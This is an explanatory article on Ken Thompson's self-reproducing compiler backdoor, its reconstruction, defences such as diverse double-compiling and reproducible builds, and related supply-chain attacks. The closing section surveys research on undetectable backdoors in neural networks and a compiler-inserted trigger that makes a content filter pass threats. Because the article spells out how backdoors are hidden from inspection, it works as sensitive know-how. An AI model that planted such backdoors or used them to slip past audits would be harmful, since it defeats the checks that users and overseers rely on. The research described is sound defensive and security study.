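# Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust": the hidden compiler backdoor and its use in debates about AI

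## The compiler Thompson built at Bell Labs and the lecture that described it

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) is the three-page printed text of the lecture that Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Labs, gave in October 1983 on receiving the Turing Award, the highest prize of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Thompson describes a way to log in to a Unix computer as any user through a hidden backdoor. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code, because he had deleted every trace of it there. Security researchers now call this kind of sabotage a trusting-trust attack. Writers on AI cite the lecture when they ask whether anyone can inspect a trained model for hidden behaviour, and what may happen once AI systems write the software that produces their successors.

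Programmers write and read a program as source code, which is text in a language such as C. A processor cannot run that text, so a compiler, itself a program, translates it into a binary, the machine-readable form that runs. Few people ever read a binary, so someone who checks a program normally reads the source and assumes that the compiler translated it faithfully. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that gives someone access or control under a condition they know, such as a secret password. Thompson hid his in the compiler's binary rather than in the more obvious place, the source code of the program under attack. He could do this because the C compiler at Bell Labs was self-compiling, meaning that its programmers wrote it in C and compiled each new version with an earlier one.

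Thompson had joined Bell Labs in 1966 and worked on Multics, an ambitious operating system that the laboratory was developing with MIT and General Electric. *A Computing Legend Speaks* (Brock, 2025) recounts that Bell Labs left the project in 1969 and Thompson started his own system, Unix. His colleague Dennis Ritchie became increasingly involved, their work produced the C language, and Thompson used C to write Unix for a new machine. The ACM honoured both men for their work on operating systems, and for Unix in particular. The selection committee, quoted in ACM Chennai's *ACM Turing Awardees 1983* (2018), praised Unix as a framework that "enables programmers to stand on the work of others". In his lecture, Thompson said he had not worked on mainstream Unix for years and would not talk about it. He instead presented "the cutest program I ever wrote", which exploits the same reliance on other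 people's work that the committee had praised.

### The Air Force report

The idea was about a decade old by then. In June 1974 two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, published the results of a successful attempt to break into Multics, at the time one of the most secure systems on the market. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Tom Van Vleck, who had written the code that stored the Multics passwords, remembers the team handing him his own password on a slip of paper.

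In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, Karger and Schell (1974) also considered how an intruder could keep access after the first break-in. The best place to hide a "trap door", their term for a backdoor, was the binary, since a change there does not appear in any program listing. However, the trap door vanished when someone recompiled the module from source, so maintenance staff could clean a system by recompiling all of it at regular intervals.

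The compiler trap door got around that precaution. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in the language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An intruder could alter the compiler to add a trap door whenever it compiled a module of the core, and to copy the alteration into the new compiler whenever it compiled itself. Recompiling the whole system would then put the trap door back. Karger and Schell judged this harder than their other attacks because the intruder would need to know the compiler's design in detail, but they thought it practical at perhaps five times a baseline cost of under $4,000. They added that a foreign agent would regard even several hundred times that baseline as a nominal sum.

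Karger and Schell did not build the compiler version, but they did plant a simpler, deliberately harmless trap door in Multics to find out whether the manufacturer would ship it. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reports that Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon, and that auditors at a General Motors site did not find it until about a year after the report. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code so that the Air Force could recompile the system itself. Van Vleck comments that this clause guaranteed nothing unless the Air Force also wrote its own PL/I compiler from scratch.

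Thompson had read the report and lost track of it. In his lecture, he credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to supply the reference. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

### Three stages

Thompson built up his program in three stages, beginning with a game from his college days: write the shortest program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. A program of this kind is called a self-reproducing program, or quine. The difficulty is that a program which prints a text has to contain that text, and here the text would have to contain itself. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice. This one-line example in the language Python comes from Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*:

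`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The part in quotation marks is a template of the whole line, with a gap, `%r`, where the template itself belongs. The final command prints the template with a copy of the template in the gap, which reproduces the line exactly. Thompson's own example, in C, stores its text as a long list of character codes and prints the list first as numbers, then again as text. He pointed out that another program can easily write a self-reproducing program, and that a self-reproducing program can carry any amount of "excess baggage", which it copies along with everything else. He would need both properties later.

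Stage two concerns something that a compiler can contain although its source code does not. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler has to turn those two symbols into a number. The relevant line of the compiler's source amounts to "if the character after the backslash is n, return `\n`". That is circular, but it works, because the binary that compiles the line already contains the number. Suppose now that a programmer wants to add `\v`, for a vertical tab:

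1. The programmer adds the matching line, `if(c == 'v') return('\v');`, and tries to compile the compiler. The existing binary rejects the new source, since it has no value for `\v`.
2. The programmer looks up the character code, which is 11, and writes `return(11)` instead. The old compiler accepts this. The programmer installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
3. The programmer changes the source back to `return('\v')`. This time it compiles, and each later version gets the number from the binary that built it.

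After the third step, the number 11 is nowhere in the source code, but every new compiler still has it. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". The quotation marks around "learning" are his, and the mechanism is modest. Somebody puts the number in the source code once, and each compiler binary then passes it to the next.

In stage three, the fact built into the compiler is a backdoor. Thompson first altered the compiler so that it mistranslated one program, the Unix `login` command. The resulting login program accepted a user's real password and also a fixed password that Thompson knew. Even a casual reader of the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second Trojan horse (a harmful function inside a program that people use for something else), aimed at the compiler itself. Whenever the altered compiler compiled its own source code,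 it inserted both Trojan horses into the result, using the technique from stage one to supply their text. As with `\v`, Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the binary and restored the clean source. Someone could then read all of the source for `login` and the compiler, find nothing wrong, rebuild both programs, and still have the backdoor in each.

### The code itself

The lecture only outlines stage three, and Thompson is coy about whether the backdoor was ever in use. He speaks of "the actual bug I planted" and then of what would follow "if this code were installed". Some readers took it for a thought experiment, and Garcia (2023), in *trusting trust code*, admitted to having always wondered whether it was one.

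At a Linux conference in March 2023, someone jokingly asked Thompson whether he still had a backdoor into every computer. He said no, but added that he had kept the code and had been waiting since the paper came out for someone to ask for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, saw the recording that September and asked for the code. Thompson sent him a file called `nih.a`, for "not invented here", containing 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares them. Cox published the code with notes on every step.

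The backdoor code is cruder than the lecture might suggest. The altered compiler checks each line of source text it reads. If the line is `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, which occurs in the login program, the compiler appends a few instructions that test whether the user has typed the password "codenih". If so, they move the login program's two pointers to the ends of the two encrypted passwords it is about to compare, so the program finds no difference between them. To identify its own source, the compiler looks for three characteristic lines in a fixed order. At the second it inserts a call to the line-checking routine, and at the third a call to a routine that writes out the complete text of the addition. The addition does nothing when a programmer has the compiler print its intermediate text instead of finishing the job, so anyone who looked at that text saw a clean program.

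Cox ran all this on an emulator of the Unix of 1975. The sizes of the binaries show the attack at work:

| Compiler used | Source code compiled | Size of the new compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Clean | Altered | 12,918 bytes |
| Altered | Clean | 12,918 bytes |

In the last row, clean source produces an altered compiler. Cox installed that compiler, rebuilt it again from clean source, rebuilt `login` from clean source, and logged in as root, the account that controls the whole machine, with the password "codenih". He had expected an intricate change deep inside the compiler and was startled to find simple text substitution. The trick still works on the present-day Go compiler. Cox wrote a version for it, removed that code from the source, rebuilt, and got a compiler that turned a program meant to print "hello, world" into one that printed "backdoored!".

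Cox also dated the original code to within a year. It does not work on the Unix release of June 1974, because the compiler in that release would not have processed its own source in the way the attack needs. The Air Force report is also dated June 1974. The files inside `nih.a` are dated as last modified on 19 June 1975. Cox thinks the code was most likely written in early 1975, more than eight years before the lecture.

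### What happened to it

Thompson released the compiler once, inside Bell Labs, to see whether anyone would find the backdoor. In 2023 he said, "I got somebody to steal it from me". The PWB (Programmer's Workbench) group, which ran its own Unix machines, took it. Ritchie told the story in November 1982 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Plotnick (1983), in *Need trojan horse info*, reposted it a few weeks before the lecture, together with a reply by John Mashey, a user of one of the PWB systems. Mashey explained why the group took a binary from Thompson's department. C was changing so fast that an old compiler could seldom compile the newest compiler's source, which is the `\v` problem in practice. PWB therefore always had to fetch the binary along with the source, and the backdoor came in with the binary.

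Cox pieced together what happened from the many tellings. PWB copied the compiler, and its login program eventually acquired the backdoor too. The group then noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. Its programmers tinkered until the self-reproduction failed, which left them with a clean compiler. The compiler had grown because a mistake by Thompson added an extra zero byte to the stored text with each generation. The copy Thompson gave Cox does not have the bug, and he did not keep the one that did.

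The witnesses disagree about the details. Linderman (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, recalled that a colleague, Larry Wehr, listed the names of the routines in the binary and found one that was not in the source code. Mashey had mentioned the same clue in 1982. It fits with the compiler's growth, which may be why Wehr looked. Accounts of how the backdoor disappeared are harder to reconcile. Ritchie wrote that it lasted several months, until someone copied a clean binary from another system. NYU lecture notes quote an earlier version from Cox, in which the backdoor disappeared when someone compiled by way of an assembly listing, a mode in which it was switched off.

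Thompson, writing in 2021, was not sure whether PWB ever understood what it had caught. Mashey's message implies that somebody did, but only because Thompson had left all his files lying around on the research machine. Both accounts can be right if the group broke the chain first and learned the cause afterwards. In the version in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006), the victim notices nothing, even when inspecting the binaries, because the compiler has also rigged the inspection tool. That version looks like legend, because the recovered code contains no such feature and the people who were there agree that PWB noticed something.

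According to a more serious rumour, the backdoor left Bell Labs. The entry *back door* in the Jargon File, Eric Raymond's dictionary of hacker slang, names the Unix Support Group as the victim (Cox corrects this to PWB) and repeats two reports that the altered login program reached BBN, a research company, where someone used it at least once under the login name "kt". Cox rejects the story because Thompson told him that the program could not have reached BBN, and because the code accepts a secret password for an existing account, so it would not have created a login called "kt". The second argument is a little weaker than Cox suggests, since BBN might have had an account of that name. But in every first-hand account the backdoor went no further than PWB, and Ritchie had promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained one. He did admit to "considerable temptation",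 because the National Security Agency was acquiring its first copy at about that time.

### The moral

Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He adds that no amount of source-level checking will protect anyone from untrusted code. His program proves this second claim, since one case of clean source and a compromised binary is enough. The first claim is much broader, and the PWB episode is evidence against it. People who were not looking for a backdoor came across this one because of the binary's size and a stray name inside it, and researchers later developed a systematic test for such compilers. But PWB was lucky, since Thompson could have avoided both clues with a little more care.

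Writing one's own compiler would not rule out a hidden bug, because other programs could carry one too. Thompson said the compiler was only a convenient example, and that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler, which turns symbolic machine instructions into binary form, or a loader, which places a binary in memory. He could even have used microcode, the layer of instructions inside the processor, so someone who trusted only code they had written themselves would have to build the processor too. The bug is harder to detect at lower levels, and a well-installed one in microcode would be "almost impossible" to find.

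That is presumably why the lecture's subtitle says "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." Thompson never argues for this in the text, and he undercuts it with a joke, warning especially against code from companies "that employ people like me". Cox, writing in 2023, doubts that attackers need a backdoor as elaborate as Thompson's when there are far easier ways in. Programmers now constantly download and run code written by strangers, and almost nobody checks it.

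After trying to convince his listeners that he could not be trusted, Thompson said he wished to moralize. He criticized the press for its treatment of the "414 gang" and the "Dalton gang", young people who had broken into computers and whom newspapers, television and films were celebrating as "whiz kids". Thompson called what they did vandalism at best and probably trespass and theft at worst, and thought that only gaps in the criminal law had saved them from serious prosecution. Legislators were about to close those gaps, so teenagers would soon face years in prison for acts that the media applauded. He had watched some of them testify before Congress, clearly unaware that they had done anything serious. He argued that breaking into a computer should carry the same social stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house, whether or not the door was locked. He did not connect this with the compiler,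 but if reading the code cannot protect anyone, security depends a good deal on what programmers would be ashamed to do.

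## Checking a compiler with a second compiler, and what that check misses

The discovery at PWB depended on the attacker's mistakes, so anyone who wants to find a backdoor like Thompson's needs a method that works even if the attacker makes none. In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer suggested, in a short posting, using a second compiler to check the first. David A. Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research institute, worked out the details, named the method diverse double-compiling and first demonstrated it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), added a formal proof and harder trials.

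### How the test works

To check a suspect C compiler that compiles itself, a tester needs its binary (A), its supposed source code (S), and the binary of an unrelated C compiler (T).

1. Compile S with A and compare the result with A. They should be identical. This is only a control, which shows that the compiler can reproduce itself and that the tester has the right settings. A compromised compiler passes it too.
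2. Compile S with T. Call the result B1. Its bytes differ from A's, because T has its own way of turning C into machine instructions. But if S really is the source of A, then B1 does the same job as A.
3. Compile S again, this time with B1. Call the result B2.
4. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit.

If A has no hidden code, it came from compiling S with a compiler that behaves as S specifies. B1 also behaves as S specifies, so compiling S with B1 should produce a binary identical to A. If A does have hidden code, that code cannot get into B2, because A never runs in steps 2 and 3.

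Thompson's compiler would fail this check. A tester who had the altered binary from Cox's reconstruction would get the same 12,918 bytes back in step 1 and see nothing wrong. In step 3, however, B1 would behave like the clean compiler and produce the 10,724-byte version, which does not match the altered binary.

The test compares the outputs of A and B1, two translations of the same program. It does not require two different compilers to produce the same binary, which they almost never do, though Wheeler has struggled to correct that misunderstanding. T could even produce code for a different kind of processor.

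The dissertation also covers compilers that do not compile themselves. For these, the tester uses T to compile the source of the "parent", the compiler that supposedly built A, and then uses the result to compile S.

### What a match proves

For the test to work, the compiler must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, and T must interpret the language as S requires. The tester also has to reproduce any settings that affect the result.

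The main security assumption is that neither T nor the machine running the test contains a matching backdoor. T can contain other backdoors as long as none of them affects this result. To fool the test, an attacker would have to make T recognise this particular source code and add exactly what is hidden in A. The attacker would also have to guess which compiler the tester will use, and the tester can choose one years after the attack, or write one and keep it secret. Writing one is less work than it sounds, since T can be very slow and only has to compile one program.

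A match is therefore strong evidence but not certainty. Wheeler's formal proof, which a theorem prover produced and a separate program checked, shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. He compares passing the test in practice to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one. A tester can strengthen the evidence by repeating the test with other compilers.

A match shows that A corresponds to S, but not that S is harmless. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that people discovered in 2016 was quietly inserting telemetry calls into the programs it compiled. The test would not normally catch this. Somebody still has to read the source code, but after a match they know that it corresponds to the program that actually runs.

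The result also applies only to the binary tested. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack in which someone adds a backdoor to the source of a compiler's second version and removes it from the third. The third version's binary can then inherit the backdoor from the second's, even though its source is clean. A tester who checked the first version, and read only the source of the first and third, would miss it. Repeating the test for every release is safest.

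### Four compilers

Wheeler ran the test on four compilers. The binaries for Fabrice Bellard's Tiny C Compiler differed at first because the compiler mishandled a conversion between number types when it compiled itself, and because it wrote two bytes into its output that it had never set. After Wheeler patched both faults, the binaries matched.

Two more trials used small Lisp compilers written by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one malicious. Both could reproduce themselves, and both correctly compiled a program for calculating factorials. The correct compiler passed the test and the malicious one failed. When Wheeler looked at the difference between the two binaries, he found code that checked for a login program, which a compiler has no legitimate reason to do.

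The fourth compiler was GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux. A colleague, Aaron Hatcher, had tried to apply the test to the GCC binaries in the Fedora Linux distribution, but the project had not recorded enough about how it built them. Wheeler therefore built his own binary from GCC's public source code and used Intel's C compiler as T. The results again differed, because GCC's build procedure was copying one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, contrary to its documentation. With that corrected, the results were identical.

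The GCC trial showed that the method works on a large industrial compiler. The trials are weaker evidence that it catches attackers, because only the malicious Lisp compiler had a backdoor, and Wheeler knew about it beforehand. Every other mismatch had an innocent cause, and some took a lot of work to explain, so a tester who finds a mismatch in practice should probably suspect an ordinary bug first.

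### Trust or verification

Wheeler draws a different lesson from the lecture than Thompson's subtitle, which falls back on trust in programmers. Nobody grows all their own food or builds their own shelter, he writes, so complaining that people trust others is a waste of time. He points out that Thompson's title is about trusting trust, not about trust itself. He thinks the problem was that nobody had a practical way to verify independently that a binary matched its source, and his test provides one.

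For compilers, Wheeler has the better argument. Thompson's attack is undetectable from the source only while everyone depends on a single line of compilers, each built by the one before. But Thompson's advice still applies, because users must still judge whom to trust. Wheeler expects few people to run the test themselves, and proposes that organisations with wide public confidence run it and publish fingerprints of the binaries that pass. Users would then rely on several unconnected parties not having planted the same backdoor, which is easier to believe than the honesty of one supplier.

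That judgement is also harder to avoid at lower levels of the system, where Thompson expected bugs to be hardest to find. Microcode is software, so the test can cover it. Chips are harder to test because comparing two of them for equality is difficult and manufacturers often keep the details secret, sometimes even from a chip's own designers.

### Rebuilding from source

A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce an identical binary. Wheeler's test depends on reproducibility, but reproducibility is useful for any program, because anyone can rebuild the program from its published source and compare the result with the binary the supplier distributes.

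Few builds are reproducible by default. *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) lists things that can accidentally end up in a binary, including the time of the build, the name of the source folder and the user's account details. The developers of Go, a programming language from Google, removed these influences one at a time. Since version 1.21, only the source code affects the contents of the Go toolchain (the compiler and the programs that come with it). Google builds each release on a Linux machine and a Windows machine, and publishes it only if the two results match.

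That does little to reassure anyone who suspects Google, so Andrew Ayer, a developer who does not work there, set up his own check. He reports in *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) that by October 2025 he had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains released since version 1.21.0. For the macOS versions, he first had to remove Google's digital signatures, which only Google can produce.

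Ayer also had to deal with Thompson's problem, because Go compiles itself. He started from version 1.4, which a C compiler can build, and worked up to version 1.20. He did this with two C compilers, GCC and Clang, on two Linux systems, and got the same bytes every time. This is much the same idea as diverse double-compiling. A backdoor from the C compiler could have survived only if GCC and Clang contained matching backdoors, which Ayer considers "vanishingly unlikely".

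Operating systems have the same problem on a larger scale. Their developers need a compiler and other tools before they can build anything, so they start from a set of ready-made binaries called a bootstrap seed. Whoever controls the seed has some control over everything built from it, so the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, have spent years shrinking theirs. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a system of more than 22,000 packages whose chain of builds starts with a 357-byte program.

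This program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments, and writes each pair as one byte. Its own source is a commented list of such pairs, so a reader can match every byte of the binary to a line of text. Guix's manual argues that the binary therefore counts as source code. Starting from hex0, the build makes a series of slightly more capable tools, then a simple C compiler, then the Tiny C Compiler and eventually GCC. However, Guix still uses a ready-made binary of about 25 megabytes to direct the first builds, so users have to trust more than the 357 bytes of hex0.

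### Four real attacks

Attackers have targeted build tools many times since Thompson's lecture, but usually with code that does not copy itself. Of four well-known cases, only Induc, a virus that appeared in 2009, copied itself through a build tool.

The Induc virus attacked Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. According to a Sophos analyst quoted in iTnews' *Virus discovered deep in Delphi programming language*, an infected program searched its host computer for Delphi. If it found a copy, it inserted its code into the source of a standard library and compiled the library. Every program built there afterwards carried the virus and could infect copies of Delphi on other machines. The virus also deleted the altered source, as F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009) notes.

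The first version of Induc did nothing except spread. Lipovský (2011) reports in *Win32/Induc.C* that it seemed to owe something to Thompson's lecture, and that a version from August 2011 downloaded other malware, including a password stealer. Induc only partly resembles Thompson's backdoor, which went from one compiler binary to the next. Induc went from a library into ordinary programs, and from those into another developer's library. Rebuilding an infected program with a clean copy of Delphi would have exposed the virus, because the new build would lack it, but rebuilding the program on the infected machine would not have.

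XcodeGhost reached iPhone apps in 2015 through altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Downloads from Apple were slow in China, so some developers got Xcode from a file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* explains that these copies silently built an extra file into apps, which sent information about the user's device to the attackers. The infected apps did not alter other copies of Xcode. Rebuilding an app with Apple's own version would have shown the difference, but it was simpler to check the digital signature on the altered installer, which revealed the added files.

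Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, briefly describe the other two. At SolarWinds, a software company, attackers installed a program called SUNSPOT on the build system. When the compiler started, SUNSPOT changed a source file, so the finished product no longer matched the company's stored source. The attack was discovered in 2020. An independent rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a different binary, and Wheeler recommends such rebuilds as the defence.

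A rebuild could have exposed the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression package for Linux, but only if it started from a copy of the source without the release's build procedure. The attacker hid the harmful code among files used in building xz, and that procedure activated it. Anyone who rebuilt xz from the same release files would have run the same procedure and got the same backdoor.

### One altered tool in NixOS

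In July 2026 Malka and colleagues tested whether trusting-trust attacks mainly concern compiler maintainers. They used NixOS, a Linux distribution with a seed of roughly twenty prebuilt programs. They left the compiler unchanged and altered `strip`, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished binaries and neither reads nor writes source code.

They assumed an attacker who can replace one program in the seed, perhaps by breaking into the system that publishes it, but who cannot change any source code or build instructions. Three conditions allow a tool to carry the attack from there:

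1. The build uses a ready-made copy of the tool before it compiles the tool from source.
2. The old copy modifies the newly compiled copy.
3. The modified copy then does the same work in later stages of the build.

`strip` meets all three. It is in the seed, and NixOS normally runs it on every program after compilation, including each new `strip`. The altered version added hidden code to every program it trimmed. This code did whatever the attacker wanted, and in a new copy of `strip` it also added itself to other programs, so the new copy was compromised even though its source was clean.

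Rewriting the lines that Thompson's compiler looked for would have stopped his backdoor from spreading. Changes to source code don't affect the altered `strip`. It also works regardless of the language a program is written in, so the infection reached software in C, Rust, Go and other languages.

The researchers used the altered seed to build the complete graphical installer of NixOS, and all 1,199 packages built successfully. For safety, their hidden code only printed a short message, and it printed nothing during builds. Of the 3,791 programs that they could start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was the Firefox browser, whose build instructions skip `strip`. The installer also passed all of NixOS's functional tests for it, which operate graphical applications and install the system from scratch on a virtual machine.

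This was a demonstration under favourable conditions. The team tested one version of NixOS on one type of processor, and other distributions may not use `strip` the same way. They also followed the infection through only one complete build from the seed, so nobody knows how well it would survive years of updates and replacement seeds. However, they deliberately made the infection easy to find. A real attacker could infect only new copies of `strip` until the intended target appeared.

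The researchers also checked the other utilities that NixOS uses in its builds and found that `patchelf`, which adjusts finished programs so that they can find their libraries, meets all three conditions, as `strip` does. The copying tools `cp` and `install` might work too. Tools such as `make` and `tar` would not, because they do not normally rewrite finished programs.

### Why the checks miss it

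Diverse double-compiling can miss a backdoor in a NixOS compiler even when the second compiler is independent. If the tester uses the same system tools for both, the altered `strip` inserts the same hidden code into the binaries on both sides of the comparison, so they match. Reproducible builds have the same weakness. Anyone who starts from the same seed gets the same backdoor, bit for bit, so the matching builds appear clean.

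Malka and colleagues conclude that neither method inspects the tools that run after the compiler. That is true of the methods as people usually apply them, but Wheeler's test can in principle cover those tools. In his dissertation, he allows the tester to treat every program that could affect the result, up to the entire operating system, as part of "the compiler" and to rebuild all of it in a separate environment. This is far more work. Wheeler left the assembler and other supporting tools out of his own GCC trial and listed recompiling a whole operating system as future work.

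A smaller check can still help if it avoids the suspect tools. When Cox verified the Go package in Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, he warned that rebuilding it with maliciously altered Ubuntu tools would only reproduce the malicious package. He therefore did the work on a Mac without any Ubuntu software, and trimmed the binaries with a short program written in Go. The results matched Ubuntu's binaries exactly. They would have differed if someone had tampered with Ubuntu's copy of `strip` in the way the NixOS team did.

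A seed that people can read addresses the problem earlier in the build. Guix compiles `strip` from source instead of starting with a ready-made copy, so an attacker would have to hide the first alteration somewhere else. The seed's 357 documented bytes leave very little room for it, but the 25-megabyte binary that directs the first builds leaves much more, which is one reason the Guix developers want to remove that binary.

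## Hidden backdoors in trained models

Even after a compiler passes Wheeler's test, somebody still has to read its source code. A neural network has no equivalent of source code to read. Training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit the training data. Nobody chooses the weights one by one, so a person could read every line of the training program and still not know what the network had learned.

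Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally. Chris Olah, one of its leading researchers, likens it to reverse engineering a program whose source code is missing. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares the network's weights to a program's binary, its architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) to the processor that runs the binary, and its neurons, roughly, to variables.

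Andrej Karpathy had already written in *Software 2.0* (2017) that training "compiles the dataset into the binary", with the dataset and the architecture as the source code. Olah disagrees. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said that ordinary software goes from a goal to source code to a binary, whereas training goes straight from the goal to the weights. The dataset does largely determine the result, as Karpathy says, but nobody can read a dataset to find out what a network will do, the way people read source code to find out what a program will do. Thompson had to delete the evidence of his backdoor from the source code, a step that someone hiding a backdoor in a network's weights may not need.

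In *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, Itay Yona argues that a neural network's weights amount to code and, since they can implement almost any function, can implement a backdoor. A skilled reverse engineer could have found Thompson's backdoor in the machine instructions, but researchers cannot yet fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Even if they made an AI system friendly to people, an attacker who could alter its weights could add a backdoor afterwards. Yona concludes that the risk will remain until researchers can fully reverse-engineer networks and control their behavior.

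That is a good reason to want interpretability, but the standard is very demanding. Olah suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel. One obstacle is that networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Yona's main technical reference also describes backdoors that even a complete view of the weights would not reveal.

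### Two backdoors with mathematical guarantees

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on sample applications. However, the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

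Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a routine to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, then checks the signature with the public key. The routine changes the model's answer only if the signature is valid.

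Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes they exist. No efficient test of inputs and outputs can then find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Thompson's backdoor was weaker in this respect, since anyone who took his login program apart could have learned the password. But someone who examines the altered model's workings can see the signature check, which is not disguised.

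The second construction also withstands inspection of the weights, but only for certain simple networks. One type computes the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)),

where x is the input. The program draws the g's and b's at random and leaves them fixed, and training sets only the w's. An attacker draws the g's from a distribution that looks like the usual one but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to x then shifts the contents of every bracket by about half a cycle of the cosine. Every cosine changes sign, and so does the answer.

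An inspector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to tell such a network from a clean one. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on the same lattice problems. The paper gives a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer, relying on the assumed difficulty of a different problem. In both cases the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The client could audit all the code and data and find nothing wrong, as Thompson's readers could with his source code.

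Neither theorem shows that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that every backdoor is undetectable. The signature theorem is very general, but it only rules out detection by testing from outside. The theorem about inspecting weights covers networks with a single hidden layer of fixed random numbers, whereas a language model has many layers and training changes nearly all its weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the key holder's. So although that backdoor is well hidden, it gives its owner no special power.

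Their own construction fixes this and works for deeper networks. Its first layer must be fixed and random and must compress the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The key lets its owner make two quite different inputs produce nearly the same output, which nobody else can feasibly do. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to ordinary image classifiers that someone else has already trained. Its proof compares the backdoored classifier with a clean one with added random noise, so it does not cover every way of telling the two apart. For language models, the known proofs depend on cryptographic methods of scrambling a program, and both teams consider these methods far from practical.

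If someone found a practical version for language models, Yona's remedy would not be enough. Interpretability methods also inspect weights, and the theorems rule out every efficient way of detecting the backdoor by doing so.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) replies to the 2022 paper and shares two authors with it. It compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

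They start from an older trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly for most inputs but not all, and a user needs x + y. The user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The u's cancel out, and each calculation is unlikely to be one the program gets wrong. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, though the user never finds out which inputs were bad.

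The 2024 paper applies this idea to models. In one case, the correct answers lie close to a linear function, in which each feature of the input adds a fixed amount per unit. To get a safe answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line through that input, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer at the input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. An attacker may have corrupted the model near the suspicious input, but the defender queries it at other points.

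The defender doesn't have to trust the model, only to check its average accuracy on samples and assume that the true answers have a known mathematical form. The paper covers linear functions, polynomials, and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Even for linear functions, the basic method magnifies errors. With 1,000 features, the model has to be about 20,000 times as accurate on most inputs as the corrected answer needs to be. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Nobody knows a comparably simple form for the correct continuation of a conversation, so it is hard to see how the method would work for a chatbot.

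### When the compiler adds the backdoor

Developers often compile a trained network before installing it on a phone or server, so that it runs faster there. This allows a nearly literal version of Thompson's attack. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) begins with his lecture and then shows that an altered compiler can add a backdoor to a clean network.

Their compiler adds a detector to the network that looks for a pattern of repetition in the input. In text, the pattern can be the spacing between occurrences of the word "and", and the pattern they chose does not occur in Wikipedia. When it appears, the network gives the attacker's answer, so a filter for harmful content lets a violent threat through. The attack always worked in their tests and did not affect other inputs. Someone who inspected the training data, the weights or the original architecture would not find the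 backdoor, because it exists only in the compiled version.

ImpNet has no counterpart to Thompson's second Trojan horse, so it does not spread to new compilers. If the attacker hid the code only in the compiler's binary, diverse double-compiling could expose it. The paper also considers an attacker who openly contributes the code as support for a new kind of chip. In that case, the only protection is a careful reviewer.

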